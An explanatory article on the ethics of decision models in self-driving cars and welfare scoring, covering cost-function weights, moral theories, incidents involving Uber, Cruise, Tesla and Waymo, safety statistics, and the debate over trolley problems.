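# The moral behaviour of decision-making models in self-driving cars and other AI products

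## What does it mean for a decision model to behave morally?

A decision model is the part of a product that turns data into a choice. A self-driving car's software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions, and its decision model picks the path and the speed. In a welfare office, a decision model may give each application a risk score, which steers officials towards some applicants and away from others. Choices like these can injure, endanger or wrong people, and people judge the choices much as they judge human conduct. The moral behaviour of a decision model is what the model does, judged by moral standards, whether or not the model understands those standards.

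Most of this behaviour occurs in ordinary situations. For example, a self-driving car on a shopping street may approach a woman who is standing at the kerb, looking at her phone. She will probably stay where she is, but if she steps off, the car may not have room to stop. The software can make the car hold its speed, slow down, brake hard or move out towards the oncoming traffic, and each option shifts some danger or inconvenience from one person to another. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) uses nearly the same case, in which software that has correctly recognised a pedestrian must still work out whether she is about to step into the road. It says a passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry eight, and nobody can predict everything that nearby traffic will do in that time. Driving therefore always carries some risk, and something has to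 determine who bears it. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) uses the term "moral design problem" for the underlying question of which values a car's decision algorithm should reflect.

### From data to choice

Engineers usually split the driving task into stages. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) lists them as perception, classification, prediction and path planning. On the shopping street, the sensors pick up an object at the roadside and the software labels it a pedestrian. The prediction stage then attaches probabilities to what she might do in the next few seconds. Last comes trajectory planning, the step in which the software compares possible paths and speeds and picks one, typically with a cost function, a formula that scores each option. The cycle repeats many times a second,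 so a car that does not brake now may brake a moment later. (Some newer systems fold several of these stages into one model that has learned to drive from recordings, and in those the scoring is much harder to find.)

A scoring model has a shorter chain. It turns data into a score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an action. In April 2023, Amsterdam began a pilot of such a model, called Smart Check, on applications for subsistence benefit. Until then, an employee had read each application and judged whether it needed investigation. According to the City of Amsterdam, the algorithm supported that employee by labelling some applications as worth investigating and showing which data had led to the label. A label sent the applicant to an investigator but did not reject the application. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains that the investigator could ask for bank statements,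 summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

What happens between a model's output and its effect on a person makes a large moral difference, and official descriptions of this step need careful reading. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review, and staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department said in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, because checking whether a claim is accurate is a milder step than investigating fraud, and an official decides before any penalty is imposed. The model would still influence whose claim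 gets checked. In the case of the car at the kerb, no official can review the model's decision before it takes effect.

### Where values enter

Suppose the prediction stage estimates a 2% chance that the woman steps out. The decision model assigns braking a penalty of 1, for the jolt to the passengers, the delay and the small danger from the car behind. It assigns a collision a penalty of w. (All these numbers are invented.) Driving on has an expected penalty of 0.02 × w, and the car brakes if that exceeds 1.

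With w = 100, the expected cost of driving on is 2, so the car brakes. With w = 20, it is 0.4, and the car keeps going, although the sensors, the prediction and the street are the same. The decision changes at w = 50. The weight also sets a probability threshold. The car with w = 100 brakes whenever the chance of a pedestrian stepping into the road is above 1%, and the car with w = 20 only when it is above 5%. In a thousand encounters like this one, about twenty pedestrians will step out. The car with w = 100 will brake every time, needlessly in about 980 cases, while the car with w = 20 will not brake for any of the twenty.

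The value of w cannot be measured. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, illustrated this with an early formula that multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and sums the results. He wrote that the hardest technical part is working out the outcomes and their probabilities, and the hardest moral part is the severity term. Keeling treats the uncertain pedestrian as two possible worlds, one in which she steps out and one in which she does not, and similarly concludes that calculating an expected value is pointless until someone has decided what counts as valuable.

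Making w very large doesn't solve the problem either. Goodall describes the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stationary queue at speed and swings into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, it looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. A car that took evasive action every time would do so many times a day and would itself be a danger.

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) gives actual weights for a related case, a crossing partly hidden by a large stationary vehicle. Thornton's formula gave 100 points for reaching the end of the road, and took away 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian and 5 for going faster than 6 metres per second with no pedestrian in view. The penalties can recur at each time step while the reward comes only once, so finishing the trip does not necessarily outweigh yielding.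 In simulation, with a pedestrian out of sight behind the vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 metres per second, crept up to the obstruction and got too close to steer round it. Thornton judged this too conservative. With a simpler rule, which cut the speed according to how much of the scene the sensors could not see, the car got past but then sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. These preliminary results show both errors of the invented example in a working planner. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues went on to run a speed controller of this type on an experimental car on a closed course.

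The same arithmetic applies to scoring models. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it for kidneys from deceased donors. The model estimates the probability p that a kidney belongs to the class that should stay in the normal order of allocation. Wrongly keeping a kidney in that order counts as a loss of 1, and wrongly removing it counts as a loss of β. The expected loss is therefore 1 − p for keeping the kidney in the order and βp for removing it, so keeping it is better when p exceeds 1/(1 + β). This threshold is two thirds if β is 0.5 and one tenth if β is 9, so a kidney with an estimated probability of one half is removed in the first case and kept in the second. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds the same structure in preventive cancer treatment, lending and fraud detection. Anyone who picks a threshold is taking a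 position, knowingly or not, on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Data can also bring values into a model before it scores any options. If the prediction stage of the car with w = 100 learned from recordings that contain few people like the woman at the kerb, it might put her chance of stepping out at 0.5% when the true figure is 2%. The expected cost of driving on would then be 0.5, and the car would not brake. The effect on her would be the same as if someone had set w too low, although nobody chose to value her safety less. The data problem took a different form in Amsterdam, where the model was meant to replicate the caseworkers' first screening, so their sense of what made an application suspicious became the standard of success.

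Some values take the form of hard constraints, which the model must not break whatever it would gain by doing so. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. When they programmed the lane markings as lines the car must never cross, it stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, blocking the traffic behind it. When they replaced that rule with a penalty for crossing the markings, the car went round the obstacle, provided that no traffic was coming the other way. They kept the ban on collisions as a hard constraint in both cases. They argue that penalising a collision a million times more heavily than a sharp turn of the wheel is a poor substitute for requiring the car to avoid collisions however sharply it must steer.

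Designers must also choose whose risk the formula counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) sets out an egoistic version that counts the risk to the car, an altruistic version that counts the risk to others, and a collective version that counts both.

### Three moral theories

Consequentialism judges an action by its outcomes or, when these are uncertain, by the outcomes one should expect. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures outcomes by the total welfare of everyone affected. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better result, because they break a duty or violate someone's rights. Contractualism bases morality on rules that everyone who must live under them could accept, or that nobody could reasonably reject.

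Gerdes and Thornton compare a cost function to consequentialism and a hard constraint to a duty. They also combine the two by having the software turn constraints into very high costs when a car cannot satisfy them all, so that it breaks the least important. This comparison is useful, but it only covers the form of a theory. A cost function that counted only the passengers' comfort would have a consequentialist form, but hardly any consequentialist would defend it. Strict rules are also a problem because a computer applies them literally. Goodall notes that a ban on harming humans would then forbid sudden braking because it gives the passengers whiplash.

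Contractualism has no such obvious counterpart in control theory. The closest idea in discussions of traffic is the "original position", John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing whose place they will occupy. MIT Media Lab's *Future forward proposal for a system of streets and autonomous vehicles* applies it to a future in which self-driving cars run as shared transport. Anyone might then be in one vehicle, in another or on foot, so the public could agree on cars that minimise harm to all more easily than if people owned their cars and knew they would be the ones inside.

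### Moral behaviour without a moral agent

The car in the kerb example does not need to know anything about ethics. People can judge what a machine does without settling whether it reasons about right and wrong, or whether it is a moral agent, something that could itself deserve praise or blame. Discussions of "moral machines" often fail to distinguish these three questions. Gerdes and Thornton keep them separate. They leave open whether a machine without free will can truly exhibit moral behaviour, but are certain that society will judge a car's actions in ethical terms regardless.

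The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of agent (Moor, 2006) and later illustrated them for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad effects on people, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is designed with ethical considerations in mind, usually safety. Moor's example is a cash machine that pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting *from* ethics, not merely according to ethics. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

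Every decision model that affects people is at least what Moor calls an ethical-impact agent. A car with a rule against collisions, or a high weight on them, is also an implicit ethical agent. The woman at the kerb is safer because somebody chose that rule or weight, but the car does not understand why it is there. A welfare model with built-in safeguards against unfairness is an implicit ethical agent too. Moor also allows for implicit *unethical* agents, which have a vice in their design, and a car whose weights ignored pedestrians would be one. No product on sale is known to be a full ethical agent.

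Systems of the third kind are harder to identify. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner whose risk formula is a weighted sum of four ethical principles. The principles therefore appear in the code, and the weights resolve conflicts between them, but the planner cannot evaluate the weights or detect a case they fit badly. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and this planner seems to be near that line. Research on "conflict-sensitive" cars, presented in AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), aims to go further towards explicit agency. Such a car would explicitly recognise that its values clash, for example when a dog runs into the road and another car is approaching. Chatbots are hard to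 classify because Moor proposed to test a machine's ethical competence mainly by asking it to justify its decisions, and a chatbot can produce a fluent justification without controlling anything on the road.

*The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that the "weaker" ethical agents on this scale are not agents at all. If this is right, calling a car an implicit ethical agent is a figure of speech, and it would be misleading if it drew attention away from the people who set the weights. The car's behaviour can still be judged, however, because driving too fast past a crossing is dangerous whether or not the car is an agent.

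### How the debate began

Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in a magazine article in 1987, but the field took shape only in the 2000s, with its first symposium in 2005. Early work was mostly about reasoning machines. Goodall describes a utilitarian program called Jeremy, which multiplied estimates the user entered for the intensity, duration and probability of an outcome's benefit. Its successor, MedEthEx, used test cases and expert judgement to weigh medical duties.

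Self-driving cars tied the subject to a real product. Google disclosed in 2010 that it was testing them on public roads, and in 2012 Gary Marcus, writing on *The New Yorker*'s website, imagined one on a bridge with a bus in its path. Goodall discussed a version of that case in 2014. He knew of no earlier published research on how a highly automated car should crash. He argued that even a perfect car would sometimes crash, and that some of the decisions before a crash would be moral ones. A human driver makes these decisions on the spot, while the car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years before.

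Much of the later work concerned trolley cases, which are imagined choices between two actions with known outcomes, each of which harms someone. Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys* that this focus hid design choices that matter far more morally. The dispute over what trolley cases can teach is still open, and it affects whom a car may endanger when it cannot avoid a crash and how it should distribute the small risks of an ordinary journey. Incidents on public roads have since led to complaints that the early papers did not predict.

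Other concerns apply beyond cars. Carmakers, governments, owners and the public all have some claim to choose the values. Rules that a programmer could once write down are harder to impose on a model that learned its behaviour from data. Scoring models may treat some groups worse than others even when their makers try to prevent it. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's model was still biased in its pilot after the city had corrected it. Some critics think machines should not make certain decisions, however well they perform. When a decision model harms someone, it may also be hard to find a person who can fairly be blamed.

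## What have self-driving cars done that drew moral criticism?

People have complained that a self-driving car on public roads was unsafe, that it broke a traffic rule because its makers wanted it to, and that a company chose a risk for other people without asking them. One incident can prompt all three complaints, and answering one may not address the others.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 70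 km/h).

The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

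The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming, but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. By the end of that second, no braking within Uber's limits could prevent the crash. Uber had programmed the car to sound a warning and slow down gradually in that situation, and not to brake hard just to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

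In terms of the kerb example, Uber had given heavy weight to avoiding needless braking and relied on the operator to catch the real emergencies. But the car didn't alert her when the delay began, and she had been looking down at her phone. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut back to one safety driver in each test car. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other.

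The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identifies the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did as contributing factors. The operator's failure hardly excuses the design, since Uber chose to depend on one person's unbroken attention. Uber later removed the delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

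### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, knocked her into the next lane and fled. A driverless taxi in that lane, run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her too. It stopped, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

Cruise designed its cars to pull over out of traffic after some types of collision and stay put after others, according to its recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software mistook this collision for a side impact and pulled over, which is reasonable after a scrape with another car but terrible when a person is under the wheels.

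In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, safety engineer Koopman (2024) built a timeline of the crash from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, so the remote staff had no time to look. Koopman argues that a car that has just lost track of a pedestrian near a collision should need a person's approval before it moves.

Koopman also criticises what the car did before anyone was hurt. During the 2.6 seconds the woman first spent crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its model predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The prediction was right, but Koopman thinks the car may still have broken California's rule on pedestrians in crossings, which requires drivers to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. When the first collision threw her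 back into the lane, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked immediately. The commissioned engineers found no hardware or software failure, so the problem was the design itself. Some Cruise staff said it was unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. Koopman replies that robotaxis will inevitably meet dangers that other people create, and must respond sensibly to nearly all of them.

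NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise's cars generally behaved around pedestrians. It opened the investigation after reports of two crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings.

Cruise was also criticised for its conduct after the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the car dragged the woman before the company briefed officials on 3 October (Cruise, 2024). At these briefings, Cruise played or tried to play a video and let it "speak for itself". In three of them, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. The law firm found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead, although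 it had interviewed no regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Regulators decide for the public which risks to allow on the road, and they cannot do that properly when a company leaves out the worst part of an accident.

### Breaking rules by design

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over a "rolling stop" setting in Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. The setting let a car pass through a junction where every road has a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph, without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could do this only if the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no related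 crashes or injuries when it issued the recall.

In October 2020, Tesla began offering a setting that let its cars roll through stop signs under certain conditions. Many careful human drivers do the same at an empty junction, but most of Tesla's conditions depended on the sensors. A full stop gives some protection to a cyclist whom the software has missed, and the setting removed that protection when the software detected nobody. *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (Claims Journal, 2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted that "there were no safety issues". Tesla agreed to disable the setting ten days after first discussing it with the regulator.

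Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, has defended a different kind of rule-breaking. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the company had been making its famously polite cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior manager at Waymo, said that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. Traffic rules forbid crossing the double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing the road, so a Waymo now crosses the line as a human would. Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car got stuck behind an obstacle because it lacked this flexibility.

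Other examples are harder to defend. One man told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front in a crossing. Police in San Bruno saw another make a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, so it is unclear whether the U-turn was a choice or a mistake. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully at stop signs, but they reportedly sometimes roll through. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins accused the company of undermining its own case for safety, but he cites only individual incidents and gives no figures for crashes before and after the change.

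### School buses and closed freeways

American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one case, a student was still in the road. According to Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop but set off again too early. The filing also describes features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, so the fault may have lain partly in how the software ranked staying stopped for a school bus against keeping out of the way of those vehicles.

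In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer pointed out that five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo had written to reassure the district about software updates. She asked Waymo to stop operating when children travel to and from school, but the company refused.

Waymo filed the recall in December 2025 and said that every affected car had received the fix by 17 November, but the incidents continued. NTSB investigators are examining two from January 2026, one involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*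 (2026). The lack of citations is mildly encouraging, but police do not see every violation, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

A Waymo car also struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. Such a crash raises questions about the car's speed as well as its reactions, because a car that brakes the instant a child appears may already have been going too fast for a street where children might. Thornton's hidden-crossing experiments addressed this problem.

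Waymo issued a recall in 2026 because some of its cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zones, "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, or both. Earlier that year, Waymo recalled cars that slowed down for flooded lanes on faster roads but might not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

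On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One of the recalls still had no fix.

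### What Waymo's safety figures measure

Waymo has the best published safety record in the industry. By March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians and 94% for those that caused serious injury or death. Fortune reports the same 82% overall reduction over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026.

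Waymo produces this comparison itself, but it publishes the method and identifies the crashes so others can check them. It includes its own cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault, using the reports that NHTSA requires. It combines police records with estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates to get the figures for human drivers. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

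Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police and raises the human injury rate to match. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's would be about 73% lower. The figure for serious injuries is not adjusted this way, so Waymo's advantage does not depend on the adjustment.

Other choices are more debatable. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, but beating the average does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo also cannot match the time of day using the mileage data, although crash rates are higher late at night. The advantage varies between cities, from 62% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, mainly because the human rates differ so much.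 None of this makes it plausible that Waymo's cars injure people more often than human drivers do on the same streets.

The count leaves out much of what people have complained about. The comparison doesn't cover the freeway incidents, and a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted.

### Do fewer injuries answer the criticism?

Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that the public holds self-driving cars to a standard it never applies to itself. His example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos stalled at dark junctions while waiting for remote staff to respond. The stalled cars made the news, although no Waymo crashed. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and that day's deaths went largely unnoticed. He reasons that if self-driving cars prevent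 injuries, more people will die if this double standard delays their adoption.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than ordinary traffic, but it does not apply to other companies. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test fleet had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Both records looked reassuring until a rare situation exposed a flaw in the design. Waymo's record covers more than forty times as many miles as Cruise's did, so a similar surprise is much less likely, though a new kind of road or a software update can raise the risk again.

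A low average also does not excuse a danger that the company could remove. A car that passes school buses should be compared with the same car with working software. If Waymo can make its cars wait without making anything else worse, the children in Austin bear a risk that benefits nobody. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, seemed to accept this. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, when announcing the recall, he cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but said high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Slotkin's argument is stronger when the same behaviour causes both the harm and the benefit, as with the stalled cars, whose caution blocked junctions but may also have prevented crashes.

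Deliberate rule-breaking draws criticism even when nobody is hurt, because other people rely on traffic rules to predict what a car will do. A child steps out in front of a school bus because its lights mean everyone else has to wait, and a driver at a four-way stop expects the others to stop too. A consequentialist will answer that a rule deserves obedience only when obeying it does some good. Crossing a double line to pass a parked truck supports that view, and few people object to it because anyone watching can see the reason. The only reason for Tesla's rolling stop was to save a few seconds. Tesla also wrote the exception into software for tens of thousands of cars, whereas a driver who rolls through a stop sign makes that decision for one car at one junction.

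Human drivers also choose risks for others without asking permission, and requiring everyone's consent would rule out driving altogether. Drivers instead need a licence, under rules that public bodies set and can change. Robotaxi companies need permits too, so the complaint about choosing risks for others is weak when officials know the risk and have agreed to it. It is much stronger against Cruise, which left officials to discover the dragging for themselves, and it has some force in Austin, where Waymo refused a public body's request for a limited pause. Waymo could have argued that a pause would put more human drivers, who have higher injury rates, on the streets around schools. According to CBT News, its statement on the recall gave no reason for the refusal.

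## Do self-driving cars face trolley problems?

As far as anyone knows, none of the incidents described above forced a car to choose between victims. Uber's car needed to brake sooner, and Waymo's cars needed to stay where they were when a school bus stopped. Yet the most famous question about self-driving cars is whom they should hit if they must hit someone. Philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything useful from that question, and many people in the industry think it is based on a mistake.

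### Drivers, surgeons and bystanders

The question comes from thought experiments in moral philosophy. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram, or trolley, who can only steer it from one track to another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one man. Foot compared the driver with a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person and sharing out the organs. The numbers are the same, but nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it.

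Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he may kill one person rather than five. The surgeon would violate the stronger duty by killing one person to avoid letting five die.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tested Foot's explanation in papers of 1976 and 1985. She replaced the driver with a bystander who can pull a switch and divert the trolley from five people to one. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so Foot's account implies that he should leave the switch alone, but most people think he may pull it. In another of Thomson's cases, a man on a footbridge could stop the trolley by pushing a very heavy stranger onto the track, and most people think he must not. Strictly speaking, the "trolley problem" is the task of explaining why these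 verdicts differ, and each scenario is a trolley case.

Keeling discusses a solution by the philosopher Frances Kamm, the Principle of Permissible Harm. Very roughly, it allows a death that is part of the event that saves the larger number, and forbids a death that is merely the means of saving them. It therefore allows turning the trolley, which both saves the five and kills the one. It forbids pushing the stranger off the footbridge, since the trolley would stop only because it hit the stranger.

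In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley onto a stranger. She imagined that he could also turn it onto himself. Morality would not require him to do that, she argued, but he may not sacrifice a stranger if he is unwilling to sacrifice himself. Her argument still allowed Foot's driver to steer towards the one man. A self-driving car resembles the driver more than the bystander, because its own movement is usually the danger.

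### The same choice on the road

In Goodall's version, a self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves into its path. The car can brake and hit the bus, or change lanes and hit the side of the bridge. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a case closer to the trolley problem. A heavy lorry leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car carrying five passengers. They will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian.

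Nyholm and Smids nevertheless think the likeness is superficial. The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, whereas groups of people decide a car's responses in advance. This difference is real, but philosophers of the trolley problem have also considered some advance decisions. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) recalls that Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance in 1996. Its designers had to program it either to always prioritize reaching the hospital quickly, even if that meant crashing into pedestrians, or to never do so.

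Trolley cases also leave out blame. Nyholm writes that students often ask whether they would go to prison for pushing a man off a bridge, and that their teachers usually tell them to set the question aside. Companies have to deal with blame after a real crash, and Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its test cars collided with a bus in 2016. Fault may also affect what the car should do. Kamm and another philosopher, Antti Kauppinen, argue that people who create a danger through recklessness may fairly bear more of the risk. Everyone on the trolley tracks is equally innocent, but a philosopher can easily change that by supposing, for instance, that the one man on the side track had cut the trolley's brakes.

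The difference over risk is harder to remove. The bystander in a trolley problem knows who will die in each case, but a car's software has only probabilities. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Roff similarly says that the car's decision depends on several overlapping probability distributions, so an engineer may be unable to say in advance which action would be right.

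### Can a car be trapped and still in control?

In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raised four problems with trolley cases, as cautions rather than a refutation. The most original is that a trolley case requires a car that cannot avoid a crash but still has enough control to decide who gets hurt, and these conditions are hard to meet together. If the car's systems have failed, it probably cannot choose anything. If it is working and moving slowly, it can choose, but the harms will seldom be equal, because a speed that kills a pedestrian may only injure a passenger whose car hits a wall. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car may not have time to control the outcome.

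Davnall goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019), arguing from vehicle dynamics that the car should make its best emergency stop in every such case.

Arithmetic supports this at town speeds. A car with good tyres on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 metres per second squared. If it starts braking at 50 km/h, 10 metres from the person ahead, it will hit them at about 21 km/h, which most people survive. Steering towards somebody else would use some of the grip needed for braking, so the car would hit that person harder.

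The argument is weaker at 100 km/h. With 30 metres to go, braking only brings the speed down to about 61 km/h. Moving two metres sideways takes less than a third of the tyres' grip, so the car could do it while braking almost as hard. If there were five people ahead and one to the side, the car could not avoid a collision but could still control which way it went. These calculations ignore software delays and the danger of skidding, and a car with good sensors would normally have detected five people much earlier. The tension Himmelreich describes therefore makes trolley cases rare, but not impossible.

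The other problems he raises concern what anyone could learn from trolley cases. These cases suit a car that follows explicit principles, but engineers increasingly train networks that contain none. They are about what one person should do, whereas people who disagree deeply about morality need a political settlement. A verdict on one case may not apply to the next, because a change in someone's age or responsibility might reverse it. A real car also cannot establish with certainty that a crash is unavoidable.

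### Keeling's defence

Keeling sorts the critics' points into four arguments and rejects them all. One, which he calls the Not Going to Happen Argument, is that trolley cases are irrelevant because cars will never encounter them. He finds cases like the bus on the bridge plausible, but says that even if they never occur, their irrelevance doesn't follow without the further premise that only cases a car will actually encounter are relevant to its design.

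He illustrates this with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law describes the behaviour of many real gases. In the same way, trolley cases isolate one feature of an action, such as whether it kills someone or lets them die, and show under ideal conditions whether that feature affects what is permissible.

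Keeling's own example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case he will slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. If only the amount of harm matters, the car must ram him. Keeling thinks it is morally permitted to brake, so something else must matter too, probably the difference between doing harm and allowing it. He is responding to Julian de Freitas and two colleagues, who had called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" for any driver. They could accept his verdict, since a main goal need not be the only one, but the example does count against any planner that only minimises deaths.

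The logic of this reply is sound. Basl and Behrends agree, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, that lack of realism alone does not make trolley cases useless, and that a critic has to say which differences block the inference. But the comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, so they know when to trust the law, whereas nobody can measure how far a verdict about a trolley case departs from the right verdict about a motorway pile-up. Keeling himself speaks only of a "not unreasonable hope" that the lesson carries over.

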